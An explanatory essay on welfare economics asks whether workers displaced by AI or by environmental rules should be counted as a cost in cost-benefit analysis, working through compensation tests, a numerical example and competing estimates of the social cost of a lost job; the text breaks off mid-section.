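# Should job displacement count as a welfare cost in the cost-benefit analysis of AI?

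## What cost-benefit analysis counts when a job disappears

Cost-benefit analysis judges a change by adding up, in money, its benefits to everyone affected and subtracting its costs. US federal agencies have had to weigh their regulations this way since 1981, according to Sunstein's *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021). The method has long been difficult to apply when a change makes a country richer but some of its people poorer. Job displacement is a clear example. Workers are displaced when they lose their jobs through no fault of their own because their employer no longer needs a person to do the work. When a company replaces a worker with an AI system, the company or its customers gain and the worker loses. Some analysts count the worker's loss as a cost to society, while others reply that most of it is a transfer to the company.

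The argument became more pressing in July 2026, when four economists (Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham) organised an open letter on AI. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days the number was near 2,000, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists names from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. One sentence of the letter, reproduced in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and "major gains in living standards" among the opportunities. Daron Acemoglu, a signatory who doubts the larger claims about AI and productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10 percent job displacement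 within a decade is likely. Judging whether AI is good on balance requires combining the risk and the opportunity in one sum, and the signatories did not say how. The two also overlap, because part of the gain in living standards consists of wages that companies no longer pay.

### The potential compensation test

In the 1930s many economists came to doubt that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If they were right, an economist could not say that cheaper bread for a labourer outweighed lost rent for a landlord, and could hardly recommend anything. Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this in 1939, using the example of the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept bread prices high to the benefit of landowners. In a passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law), he argued that the economist need only show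 that the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who lost, and that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was "a political question".

John Hicks took up the idea in the same year in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks 1939). He observed that almost any reform in a market economy changes prices, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts people on the other. If reforms had to leave everyone unharmed, almost none would pass. Hicks therefore let a reform pass if the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead, whether or not they do. This is called the potential compensation test, or Kaldor-Hicks test.

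Arnold Harberger turned the test into working practice in 1971 with three postulates. *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011) restates them. First, a unit of a good is worth what a buyer in a competitive market will pay for it. Second, it costs the lowest price its supplier would accept. Third, the analyst adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them, so a dollar counts the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one. Hicks had already recognized that the third is a convention. He compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles, and he remarked that equal weights are only one possible system of weights. Another system uses distributional weights, which are multipliers that make a poorer person's dollar count for more.

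Under Harberger's rules, a loss is a transfer if somebody else gains the same amount, because the total doesn't change. If nobody does, it is a real resource cost, meaning output, time, skill or health that society as a whole loses. The US Department of Transportation applied this reasoning to new jobs in its 2016 guidance for grant applicants, which a reader quotes in a comment on Pannell Discussions' *BCA challenges* (2022). The employee's gain is the employer's cost, so a new job adds nothing to net benefits unless it makes workers more productive. If this reasoning is right, it should also apply when a job is lost.

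The same distinction applies to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide. Suppose 100 bookkeepers lose their jobs, and their search for new ones lowers the pay of every other bookkeeper in town. The other bookkeepers lose, but their employers gain as much. Now suppose the data centre that replaced them runs a diesel generator at night. The neighbours lose sleep, and their loss isn't a gain to anyone else. Hicks treated price changes as part of the ordinary working of the market. In his view, the cases that upset the market's efficiency are those where people affect one another in ways nobody pays for.

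Displacement looks like the bookkeepers' pay, not like the generator. On this view, a company that dismisses a worker is like a customer who leaves one bakery for another. But the argument holds only if the worker moves promptly into other work that is worth what it pays. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the economy as always in equilibrium, with every market cleared. AI on the scale the letter's signatories have in mind would strain that assumption more than any other.

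### One hundred jobs

Suppose a company pays 100 workers $50,000 a year each, or $5 million in total. It dismisses all 100 and buys an AI system that does the same work equally well for $2 million a year, saving $3 million a year. Suppose also that the $2 million is a real cost, the value of what the chips, electricity and engineers behind the system would otherwise have produced.

Society's gain depends on what the 100 workers do next. Suppose other employers hire them at once at $50,000 a year, and each produces output worth that salary. The country keeps the company's output and gains $5 million of new output, less the $2 million of resources the AI system uses. The net gain is $3 million a year, the same as the company's saving, and no worker is worse off.

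If the new jobs pay $40,000, the new output is worth $4 million and the gain falls to $2 million. The company still saves $3 million, but $1 million of that is pay the workers have lost, so it isn't a net gain. Economists call this lost pay a worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere.

The reason the workers used to earn the extra $10,000 does not affect the total. If a union had bargained for it, it is easy to see as a transfer. This is less obvious if the money was the reward for a skill that only this company could use, because the skill now has no use. But the company still gets the work that the skill used to do, because the AI system supplies it, and the $4 million already reflects the fall in what the workers can produce.

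Displaced workers rarely find new jobs at once. If the 100 workers spend six months unemployed before starting at $40,000 a year, the country loses half a year of their new output, a one-time loss of $2 million. This is an adjustment cost, the loss while workers move to new jobs. But people also use the time to care for children, repair their homes or rest. What this is worth to them, apart from any benefit payments, is called the value of nonwork. If it equals half the new wage, six months is worth $10,000 per worker, or $1 million for all 100, so the net cost of the wait is $1 million. The calculation leaves out unemployment benefits because taxpayers lose what the workers receive.

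A one-time loss of $2 million is small beside a gain of $2 million a year. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 5 percent, that gain has a present value (its worth today, with later amounts discounted) of about $15.4 million. The six idle months reduce that by about an eighth. The lower wage matters more, because at a wage of $50,000 the ten years would have been worth about $23.2 million.

The table gives the first year in each case, in millions of dollars.

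| What the 100 workers do next | Company's saving | Workers' loss | Saving less loss | Value of what the workers do next, less the cost of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New jobs at once at $50,000 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| New jobs at once at $40,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Six months idle, then $40,000; idle time worth nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Six months idle, then $40,000; idle time worth half the new wage | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
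| No work again; time worth nothing | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The last two columns agree in every row. The AI system costs $20,000 a year for each worker it replaces, so it passes the test as long as the average displaced worker goes on to do something worth more than $20,000 a year.

### Two ways to get the sum wrong

Subtracting the workers' $5 million in lost wages from the company's $3 million saving gives a loss to society of $2 million a year, as in the last row of the table. That figure is right only if none of the 100 workers ever works again and their time is worth nothing to them. The method fails in general because the company's saving is the wage bill less the price of the machine. Subtracting the whole wage bill therefore always leaves a loss equal to the price of the machine, even for tractors and spreadsheets.

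The social cost of a lost job can still be large. In *Including Jobs in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2011), the economist Timothy Bartik proposed two measures of the benefit of employment, one based on workers' reservation wages (the lowest pay they would accept) and one based on their earnings. In *The Social Value of Job Loss* (2015), he estimated that the social cost of a lost job in the United States has a present value in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is far less than the job's earnings, partly because labour markets adjust.

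Enthusiasts for a new technology tend to count its benefits twice. Suppose the technology saves a company $3 million a year. The company sells a million units a year, and competition forces it to cut its price by $3. Customers now have the $3 million, and the company's profit is back where it began. An analyst who lists both "savings to employers, $3 million" and "lower prices for consumers, $3 million" has double-counted the same money. If the company cuts its price by only $1, customers get $1 million and the owners keep $2 million, so the total is still $3 million.

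The price cut also adds a small benefit by attracting new buyers. They get consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to them and what they pay. If the $3 cut brings in 100,000 extra sales and the company sells each extra unit at cost, the new buyers gain about $1.50 a unit on average, or $150,000. The analysis should add this to the $3 million already counted.

### The counting rule

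Simple algebra shows when to subtract the workers' lost earnings. *W* is the old wage bill, *C* is the yearly cost of the AI system, and *V* is the value of what the workers do next, including the value of any time out of work. *V* is the social opportunity cost of their labour, meaning what society gave up by keeping them in the old jobs.

- The company and its customers gain *W − C*.
- The workers lose *W − V*.
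- Society gains the difference: (*W − C*) − (*W − V*) = *V − C*.

The old wage drops out. It settles how the company and the workers share the result, and has no effect on its size.

An analyst who measures the benefit of AI as employers' savings or lower prices has measured *W − C*, and must subtract the workers' lost earnings, *W − V*, once. An analyst who starts from *V*, the value of the released labour in its next use, has already accounted for the lower earnings. With the $40,000 jobs, both methods give $2 million, as 3 − 1 by the first and 4 − 2 by the second. Reporting only the company's saving gives $3 million, which is too high. Starting from the $4 million of new output and also subtracting the workers' lost $1 million gives $1 million, which is too low.

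Gross domestic product, the market value of what a country produces, follows the second method. In the example, GDP and the country's income both rise by $2 million, which is the company's extra $3 million minus the workers' lost $1 million. So an analyst who deducts displaced workers' lower wages from a forecast rise in GDP counts that loss twice. GDP does leave out the value of nonwork, so the six idle months reduce GDP by $2 million but welfare by only $1 million. If the forecaster assumes that everyone always has a job, the forecast leaves out the idle months, and the analyst has to deduct their welfare cost.

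Hicks addressed the opposite mistake in 1939. He measured the producers' loss when a firm closes as the difference between their earnings there and what they could earn elsewhere. He warned against counting what they then produce elsewhere as a further gain, because in a competitive market its value equals earnings that the calculation has "already accounted for".

*V* and *C* need more care in some cases. Where employers have the power to pay workers less than they produce, as Hicks allowed, the labour is worth more in its next use than the new wage. If the new employers pay $40,000 for work worth $44,000, society's gain is $2.4 million. If other job-seekers would have filled the new jobs, the output is not new, and the analyst has to trace what happens to the people the 100 displaced. Earnings should be measured before tax, because part of the loss from lower earnings falls on the treasury.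 Any part of the $2 million fee that is pure profit to the AI vendor is a transfer, so the real cost is lower. Hicks wanted economists to be "very sure" that workers and equipment would move to more productive uses before recommending that redundant firms close.

Large changes pose a further problem. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that when a change gives a country more of one good and less of another, the compensation test can approve both the change and, once it has happened, its reversal. This contradiction cannot arise if relative prices stay the same, which cost-benefit studies ordinarily assume, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. That assumption holds for one hundred lost jobs, but a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", which the letter's signatories think possible, would certainly change relative prices across the economy,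 leaving no obvious set of prices to use in the calculation.

### Health, status and who pays

Every figure so far is a wage, a price, or an hour valued at some fraction of a wage. Sunstein imagines a pollution rule that costs $900 million a year, brings $1.35 billion in benefits and puts 3,000 people out of work. Standard practice leaves those job losses out of the calculation. But Sunstein writes that people who lose their jobs suffer in their self-worth and daily life, and that they may lose secure housing and food and see their families and their children's schooling disrupted.

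In principle, the compensation test can count all this. A worker is fully compensated only when he or she is as well off as before, and a worker who is ill or ashamed is worse off even on the same pay. In practice, analysts count only earnings. In the example with $40,000 jobs, society gains $20,000 a year for each displaced worker, so the AI system would fail the test if the damage to health and standing were worth that much to each of them, on top of the lost pay. That damage is hard to value. Sunstein points out that how much people will pay for something depends on how much money they have, and someone newly out of work has little. The amount a person could afford to pay to keep a job may be far below the amount that would make up for losing it.

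Even with better measurement, the analysis would not count who bears the loss. The $2 million total is the same whether the company shares its saving with the 100 workers or keeps all of it. Cayford (2023), in *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise*, concludes that nothing about welfare follows from compensation that nobody pays. He imagines a hungry woman with a piece of pie that she would sell for a dollar, and a well-fed man who would pay slightly more than a dollar for it. If she sells, both are better off. If he takes the pie without paying, the change still passes the compensation test because he could have compensated her, though she is miserable and he has barely noticed. Cayford is right about the logic. He also holds that Kaldor and Hicks meant actual payment to be part of any verdict on welfare, and that later economists dropped it. That is harder to reconcile with what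 Kaldor and Hicks wrote, since Kaldor left payment to politics and Hicks denied that there was any ground for saying it "ought always to be given". Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, has the more modest reading that the test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency, so passing it shows only that a change has made the total larger.

Hicks wrote that reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He advised economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating the losers, and to count the cost of the compensation itself. Taxes raised to pay the 100 workers their lost $1 million a year might discourage some production. If they discouraged 30 cents' worth for each dollar raised, society's gain would fall from $2 million to $1.7 million.

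Hicks, however, was inclined to leave losses from inventions uncompensated. In a footnote he considered the harsh view that losers deserve nothing because they ought to have allowed for the risk, and he thought it "probably a decisive consideration" for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. AI is an invention, so on this reasoning the 100 workers would have no claim to compensation. But the reasoning holds only if they could have foreseen the risk when they chose their trade. Tom Cunningham, one of the four organisers of the 2026 letter, described the position of professional economists that summer as "driving in the fog", and a bookkeeper probably could not have seen the risk more clearly.

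## Jobs lost to environmental rules: the dispute over a price per job

In Sunstein's hypothetical, a pollution rule puts 3,000 people out of work, and standard practice leaves those job losses out of the cost-benefit analysis. American lawyers and economists have argued about that omission since around 2011, when the *Wall Street Journal* ran an opinion piece headed "The Latest Job Killer from the EPA" (the Environmental Protection Agency). One camp wants agencies to multiply the number of lost jobs by a price per job and count the total as a cost. For a worker earning $50,000 a year, estimates of that price range from about $500 to more than $260,000, depending on the method. The estimates differ partly because economists use different evidence and partly because they are pricing different things.

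### What agencies add up and what they only report

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) 2003 guidance. Under the circular, estimates of costs and benefits should reflect the real use of resources, so agencies leave transfers out of both and discuss them separately, in terms of who gains and who loses. Under OMB's 1992 *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, analysts of federal programmes also assume that workers and machines would be fully employed anyway, and do not count the extra jobs that public spending is supposed to create.

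With full employment, a separate line for jobs adds little, because a laid-off worker soon finds another job at about the same pay. In *Jobs and Environmental Regulation*, Hafstead and Williams (2019) quote the economist's stock reply to politicians, that "jobs are a cost, not a benefit", and think it largely correct, because labour used for one thing is not available for another. Their reservation is that analysts usually use the wage to measure the value of what the worker would otherwise have done, which works if everybody who wants a job has one but not for a worker who would otherwise be involuntarily unemployed.

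Agencies still have to report on jobs. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to evaluate "potential losses or shifts of employment". In its list *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, includes material harm to jobs among the things that make a rule "economically significant". So a typical analysis gives a figure for net benefits and, separately, an estimate of jobs without a dollar value.

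A price per job has to be multiplied by an estimate of how many jobs a rule adds or removes, and those estimates are weak. Since 2010 the EPA has relied heavily on a method that Richard Morgenstern, William Pizer and a colleague published in 2002. It splits a rule's effect on an industry's employment into three parts: cleaning up takes work, which adds jobs; the new equipment may need more or fewer workers per dollar of output; and higher prices cut sales, which removes jobs. In four heavily polluting industries, the three effects added up to an average gain of 1.55 jobs per $1 million spent on pollution control, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Estimating the Job Impacts of Environmental Regulation* (Belova, Gray and colleagues, 2015) reports that when researchers applied the method to more industries and years, the estimates ranged from 1.7 jobs per $1 million in one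 direction to 31 in the other. For a $100 million rule, that is 170 jobs one way or 3,100 the other. Morgenstern and Pizer, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, now advise great caution in using their method.

### The case for a price

*Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), by the University of Chicago law professors Masur and Posner, describes how agencies predict a rule's layoffs and weaken or drop the rule if the number seems too high. The agencies don't disclose the threshold or explain how they weigh lost jobs against net benefits. On this account, job losses already influence the decision, but at an unstated price per job. Masur and Posner wanted agencies to predict the unemployment, put a dollar value on it and include it with the rule's other costs and benefits.

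Masur and Posner's price per lost job covers the lower earnings of people whose skills are no longer in demand, the cost of looking for work, and the unhappiness of being unemployed. The Regulatory Review's *The Unemployment Costs of Regulation*, which summarises a later chapter by the same pair, puts the wage part at $100,000 per laid-off worker over a lifetime, a figure they took from studies of mass layoffs. The economists Robert Haveman and David Weimer, who criticised the proposal in 2015, apply this figure to a worker who receives $50,000 a year in pay and benefits, which makes it two years' compensation. According to them, Masur and Posner add up to $160,000 in external costs, mostly for higher mortality among the unemployed. "External" is a loose word here, since an early death harms the worker first. The total can therefore reach $260,000, more than five times the worker's annual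 compensation.

Even that makes no difference for the largest rules. The Regulatory Review compares job losses of about $9 billion from the Clean Air Act with benefits of between $160 billion and $1.6 trillion. Masur and Posner's counterexample is an EPA rule for the paper industry, with benefits of nearly $160 million and an expected loss of almost 6,000 jobs. When they include the cost of unemployment, the rule has a net cost of $411.6 million. The difference of about $570 million equals 5,700 jobs at $100,000 each, which suggests that the $160 million was already net of compliance costs. If so, the rule's benefits exceed its costs only when each lost job is priced below about $28,000.

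The comparison also depends on the period it covers. If the $160 million arrives every year and the layoffs happen once, the rule makes up a $570 million loss in under four years.

### Whether the employer's costs already include the loss

The obvious objection is double counting. A firm that lays off a worker saves the wage, so its saving seems to cancel the worker's loss, and the compliance costs already reflect that saving. Masur and Posner answer that a profit-seeking firm does not really save money by the layoff. It would not have kept a worker who cost more than he or she brought in, so it loses too.

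An example shows when they are right. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year making paper worth $55,000 after the cost of materials. A rule makes the production line unprofitable, and the worker moves to a job that pays $40,000.

- The mill has lost $55,000 of output and saved $50,000 of wages, so it is $5,000 worse off.
- The worker is $10,000 worse off.
- Society has given up $55,000 of paper and gained $40,000 of something else, a loss of $15,000.

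The two private losses add up to the social loss without double counting, but only if the agency has entered the mill's loss as $5,000. If it has counted the full $55,000 of lost output as a cost of the rule, that figure already includes the old wage, and the analyst should credit the $40,000 of new output and deduct nothing more.

The company that replaced 100 workers with AI gained from the layoffs, whereas the mill loses, but the counting rule is the same.

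Some economists would exclude costs such as job search for another reason, which is that they are second-order, arising only through some intervening step. Masur and Posner see no coherent ground for this, and it is hard to find one, since six months of job search uses up something of value just as a smokestack filter does.

### How long a worker's loss lasts

The price per job depends mostly on how long earnings stay low. *The Employment Impact of Regulation*, a Mercatus Center think tank paper that argues for adding displacement to agency analysis, puts the cost at nearly three years of lost earnings per displaced worker in bad economic times. Haveman and Weimer think such figures, which come from mass layoffs, are too high for the scattered job losses that a regulation usually causes. When a big plant closes, local unemployment jumps well above the national rate. The workers in those studies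 had been at their firms a long time, so they had more skills that were useful only there. The researchers also assumed the loss would last 20 years, but other studies suggest that most of it is over in about six.

They calculated their own price for the loss of a job by a worker who earns $40,000, when unemployment is around 10 percent. They assume 30 weeks without work, a rough average of how long unemployment spells lasted after the recessions of the early 1980s and late 2000s, followed by six years of pay that is 6 percent lower. Together these losses equal 95 percent of a year's compensation, mostly from the weeks without work. Job search adds 6 percent, and depression adds 2 percent, based on a 13-percentage-point rise in its prevalence at about $5,700 a case.

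Harm to the worker's children adds 13 percent. A parent's job loss cuts family income by about 8 percent, which they estimate leads to 0.045 fewer years of school for each child and about $200 a year less in adult earnings. They add half as much again for nonmonetary effects.

They "heroically assume" that the stigma of unemployment takes away three-tenths of a person's quality of life, and they value that loss based on the person's unemployment benefit, which gives 7 percent. As they admit, the result looks perverse, because the poorer the unemployed worker is, the lower the estimated cost of the stigma. Sunstein raised the same difficulty about measuring harm by what people can pay.

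The items add up to 123 percent of pay, or $49,200. Haveman and Weimer subtract $20,000 for the value of nonwork, which they set at half the old pay, leaving a social cost of $29,200. They put no price on deaths because they judge the evidence too weak, and they suspect that $29,200 is still too high.

Haveman and Weimer compare this $29,200 cost with their result for the same layoff at full employment, a gain of $39,600, and conclude that high unemployment turns a large gain into a large cost. The comparison overstates the effect because the two figures measure different things. The $39,600 is the value of the labour that the firm releases for other uses, the *V* of the counting rule, less a small search cost. It belongs in an analysis that counts all the firm's lost output as a cost of the environmental rule. The $29,200 starts from the pay the worker would have kept, so it measures the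 worker's own loss, *W − V*, and belongs in an analysis that counts the firm's lost profit instead. Measured the second way, the layoff costs $400 at full employment, for a short job search, and $29,200 in a slump. Haveman and Weimer also credit a full year of free time to a worker who is unemployed for 30 weeks. Crediting only 30 weeks would raise the cost to about $37,000.

### Pricing the job instead of the worker

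Haveman and Weimer estimate the cost of a lost job by tracking one person. Bartik, whose 2015 estimate put that cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, instead tracks the job, which would have paid someone every year, long after the current holder retired.

When a job is lost, its holder is out of work, but the local labour market gradually absorbs the loss. Other employers can hire more easily and at slightly lower pay, so they take on more people, and some workers move away. The lower pay is partly a transfer, as it was for the bookkeepers, and the free time of people out of work has some value. Bartik (2013), in *Social Costs of Jobs Lost Due to Environmental Regulations*, therefore estimates the social cost at 8 to 32 percent of the earnings attached to the job. That is plausibly more than $100,000 in present value per permanently lost job, in 2012 dollars. The cost is higher for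 older workers, for well-paid jobs and when unemployment is high.

An example helps reconcile the percentage and the dollar figure. A $50,000 job that would have lasted indefinitely has a present value of $1 million at a discount rate of 5 percent. Eight to 32 percent of that is $80,000 to $320,000. If the job would have disappeared after 20 years anyway, the range falls to about $50,000 to $200,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how long the job would have lasted, and the estimated loss from cutting a job today is smaller if its trade was expected to vanish within a decade.

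Bartik nonetheless considers job losses less important to the analysis than Masur and Posner do. He concludes that for most environmental rules, the cost of lost jobs is less than 10 percent of the other costs, so including it will seldom change whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. The paper rule is an exception because its net benefit was small and the number of jobs lost was large.

### What happened to workers after 1990

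These prices combine findings from many settings. *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (Walker 2012) instead followed workers affected by one set of rules. The US government sets limits for common air pollutants, and when a county exceeds one, its polluting plants face stricter and more expensive controls. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 added a standard for PM-10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, and 133 counties were then over the limit for at least one new pollutant. The amendments also required every polluter to hold an operating permit, which allowed Walker to identify the plants in each county that the rules covered.

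Walker matched the permits to confidential Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. The study tracks the earnings of people who worked at newly regulated plants before the change, wherever they went afterwards, including months with no earnings. Tracking workers rather than plants matters because firms tend to lay off their newest or least productive workers first, so average pay at a plant can hold steady or even rise while the people who left do badly.

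Average earnings in the group fell by more than 5 percent in the three years after the rules took effect and began to recover only after about five years. The total loss was 23 percent of a worker's earnings before the change. Nearly all of it fell on people who left their firms, and those who stayed saw no discernible change in pay. Walker estimated forgone earnings across all the workers at more than $9 billion in 1990 dollars, though according to Belova and colleagues the version published in 2013 gives $5.4 billion. Most estimates put the health benefits about a hundred times higher. The people who gained could easily have compensated the workers, but the programmes meant to do this covered far less than the workers lost.

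Belova and colleagues point out that the value of a worker's time out of work has to be subtracted from forgone earnings to get a social cost. The 23 percent is an average over everyone in the plants, most of whom kept their jobs. After five years, employment was about 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Assigning the whole loss to that 15 percent gives about one and a half years' pay per lost job. This estimate is crude because some of the decline came from people the plants never hired, but it is well above Haveman and Weimer's price per job and not far below Masur and Posner's $100,000.

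### Lost jobs without layoffs

A rule can remove 1,000 jobs from an industry without causing 1,000 layoffs. Hafstead and Williams note that US employers replace roughly 40 percent of their workers in a typical year. An industry with that turnover could shrink by a fifth in one year by halving its hiring. Their simulations suggest that regulated industries shrink mainly by hiring less, as does a study of a nitrogen oxides trading programme under which manufacturing employment fell by 1.3 percent.

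The number of unemployed people is the same whether an industry lays off workers or hires fewer, because the people it would have hired keep looking for work. Hiring fewer has a lower cost, though, because workers who never joined a firm have no firm-specific skills to lose. The exceptions are plant and mine closures, which concentrate the damage in one place, and industries such as coal that were already shrinking for other reasons.

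Jobs also reappear elsewhere. Studies that compare regulated counties with unregulated ones tend to miss this or count it wrongly. The best-known such study found that counties over the air-quality limits lost 590,000 jobs relative to other counties between 1972 and 1987. If a foundry moves 50 jobs from a county over the limits to one under them, the first loses 50 and the second gains 50. The comparison then shows a gap of 100 jobs, although the country has lost none.

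Hafstead and Williams avoid the problem by modelling the whole economy, including the time workers take to find jobs. In their two-sector version, a pollution tax mostly moves jobs from dirtier industries to cleaner ones, with very little net loss. A more detailed version, with 22 private industries and government, gives much smaller job losses than older models. Those models assumed full employment and converted changes in hours worked into "full-time equivalent" jobs. President Trump used figures from one report based on the older method in his speech on leaving the Paris Agreement.

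The model gives no price per job, but it changes how many jobs a price should be multiplied by. Suppose a rule removes 100 jobs from one industry and 95 appear in others. Multiplying all 100 by a price based on long unemployment for every worker overstates the cost. Counting only the net loss of five leaves out whatever the other 95 workers lost in moving.

### One $50,000 job

The table applies each method to the same job. Haveman and Weimer's percentages are scaled up from $40,000, and the Bartik row uses the indefinite job from the example above.

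| Method | Cost of one $50,000 job | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice, full employment | About $500 | A few weeks of job search |
| Walker | $11,500 | Average lost earnings of everyone in a newly regulated plant, including those who kept their jobs |
| Haveman and Weimer, 10 percent unemployment | $36,500 | Lost earnings, search, stigma, depression and harm to children, less a year's free time at half pay |
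| Masur and Posner, earnings only | $100,000 | Lifetime earnings lost by a laid-off worker |
| Mercatus Center | Nearly $150,000 | Earnings lost by a worker displaced in bad times |
| Masur and Posner, with external costs | $260,000 | The $100,000 plus up to $160,000, mostly for deaths |
| Bartik | $80,000 to $320,000 | A job that would have lasted indefinitely, whoever held it |
| Hafstead and Williams | No price per job | Few net losses, because most jobs move to other industries |

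Haveman and Weimer differ from Masur and Posner mainly over how long pay losses last. The increase from $36,500 to $100,000 comes mostly from counting two decades of much lower pay instead of six years of slightly lower pay. The further increase to $260,000 comes almost entirely from mortality. Bartik's figures look as high as Masur and Posner's, but the two don't conflict, because many workers hold a job that lasts indefinitely.

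For a layoff in ordinary times, outside a town that depends on one plant, the evidence fits a price of between half a year's and two years' pay. The $260,000 figure is justified only if job loss causes early death to the extent that Masur and Posner suppose, and Haveman and Weimer are right that the studies they reviewed do not establish a causal link. A price of zero would be right only if laid-off workers could move to comparable jobs without loss, and the workers Walker studied could not.

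### A price that applies to every policy

Haveman and Weimer argue against Masur and Posner that if losing a $50,000 job costs society $260,000, then spending $250,000 to save one such job passes a cost-benefit test. By the same reasoning, strict European laws against dismissal, which economists commonly regard as wasteful, might be efficient.

The same reasoning applies to inventions. The company that replaces 100 workers with AI saves $3 million a year, worth about $23.2 million over ten years. At $100,000 a worker, a price that already includes any fall in later pay, the layoffs cost $10 million and the change passes a cost-benefit test. At $260,000 a worker, the layoffs cost $26 million and the change fails. An analyst who accepts the higher price for a clean-air rule has no obvious reason to reject it for software.

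Masur and Posner accept much of this. They think a cost-benefit analysis should count workers' benefits from an industry along with the industry's other benefits, so regulating even a harmful industry out of existence may reduce welfare.

Haveman and Weimer propose varying the price per job with the state of the labour market. Hiring an unemployed worker at $40,000 costs society $8,800 in the first year when unemployment is high, but $45,600 at full employment, once recruitment and training are included. A scheme that creates or protects jobs can therefore cost society much less in a slump than in a boom.

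In their figures, a hire also offsets only part of the cost of a job loss. Losing a job costs 123 percent of a year's pay before subtracting the value of free time, while a new job halfway through the spell of unemployment saves about 42 percent. An agency that repeals a rule and brings jobs back to an industry therefore cannot calculate the benefit by reversing the sign on the old estimate, even if the number of jobs is the same.

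Deregulation also complicates the count, because repealing a pollution rule may keep a mill open but ends work for the people who build, run and inspect pollution controls. For both groups, Hafstead and Williams's test is what the workers would otherwise be doing. If a mill that stays open hires people away from other jobs, the repeal has created no benefit through employment, however many people the mill employs.

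This question has become more active since 2025, though the guidance on jobs has barely changed. In Executive Order 14192, the White House (2025) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4, which had recommended distributional weights, and to reinstate the 2003 text. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), who peer-reviewed the 2023 draft, still argues, with some caveats, that the old text needs revising. For now, transfers are excluded from net benefits, and there is no official price for a lost job.

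The order also gives agencies a strong reason to find savings. Under the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), an agency generally takes ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation, and the savings must fully cover the new rule's costs. OMB followed in October 2025 with a memorandum on repeals, and an outline of it by the lawyer Walter Wright lists "private-conduct liberty benefits" among its headings. If agencies can weigh a benefit as difficult to measure as liberty, it is hard to argue that unemployment is too vague to value. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026), the legal scholar Dan Farber disputes the EPA's arithmetic on its repeals and calls the claimed savings "based more on spin than economics". A price per job would increase the savings from a repeal that prevents layoffs at a mill and reduce the savings from one that closes a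 firm that makes filters.

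## Mass layoffs: what workers lose and how much of it society loses

Masur and Posner based their $100,000 estimate of the cost of a lost job on studies of mass layoffs, which Haveman and Weimer thought overstate the cost of ordinary job losses. The studies follow displaced workers for up to 20 years, so they are good evidence of what workers lose. They are weaker evidence of what society loses, because earnings records show people's pay, not the value of their work.

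### How a displaced-worker study works

Suppose a worker loses a $50,000 job and is earning $45,000 five years later. The loss is more than $5,000 a year if colleagues who kept their jobs have had raises, and less if the whole industry has cut pay. Researchers therefore compare displaced workers with similar workers who stayed. If displaced workers' pay has fallen by $5,000 while the other workers' pay has risen by $5,000, the estimated loss is $10,000 a year.

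*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) set the pattern for this research. It used quarterly earnings for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986, linked to information about employers, to compare about 9,600 people who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with about 14,000 who stayed.

Each worker in the sample had been with the same firm since at least 1974. The records do not include reasons for leaving, but long-serving workers seldom quit, so a departure was probably a layoff. A firm that dismisses only a few people may also pick those whose pay would have been disappointing anyway. Jacobson and colleagues therefore concentrated on firms whose employment had dropped more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak, where workers' own poor performance is unlikely to explain their departure.

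The years before the layoff are a check on the comparison, since the two groups' pay should move together until trouble starts. Their pay did move together until about three years before the separation, when the displaced workers' pay began to slip. An analyst with only one year of earlier pay data would have measured the loss from an already depressed level and estimated it to be nearly 50 percent smaller.

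Six years after a mass layoff, workers were earning 25 percent less than expected, with little sign of recovery after the third year. People who left firms without mass layoffs lost about half as much at first and caught up within three to five years. Some of them had probably quit rather than been laid off, but the result gives some support to Haveman and Weimer's view that scattered job losses do less lasting damage.

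### Losses in good and bad years

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main sample was men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people and lost their jobs when its workforce shrank by 30 percent or more. In simplified form, their equation is:

earnings = *a* + *g* + *x* + *d* + error

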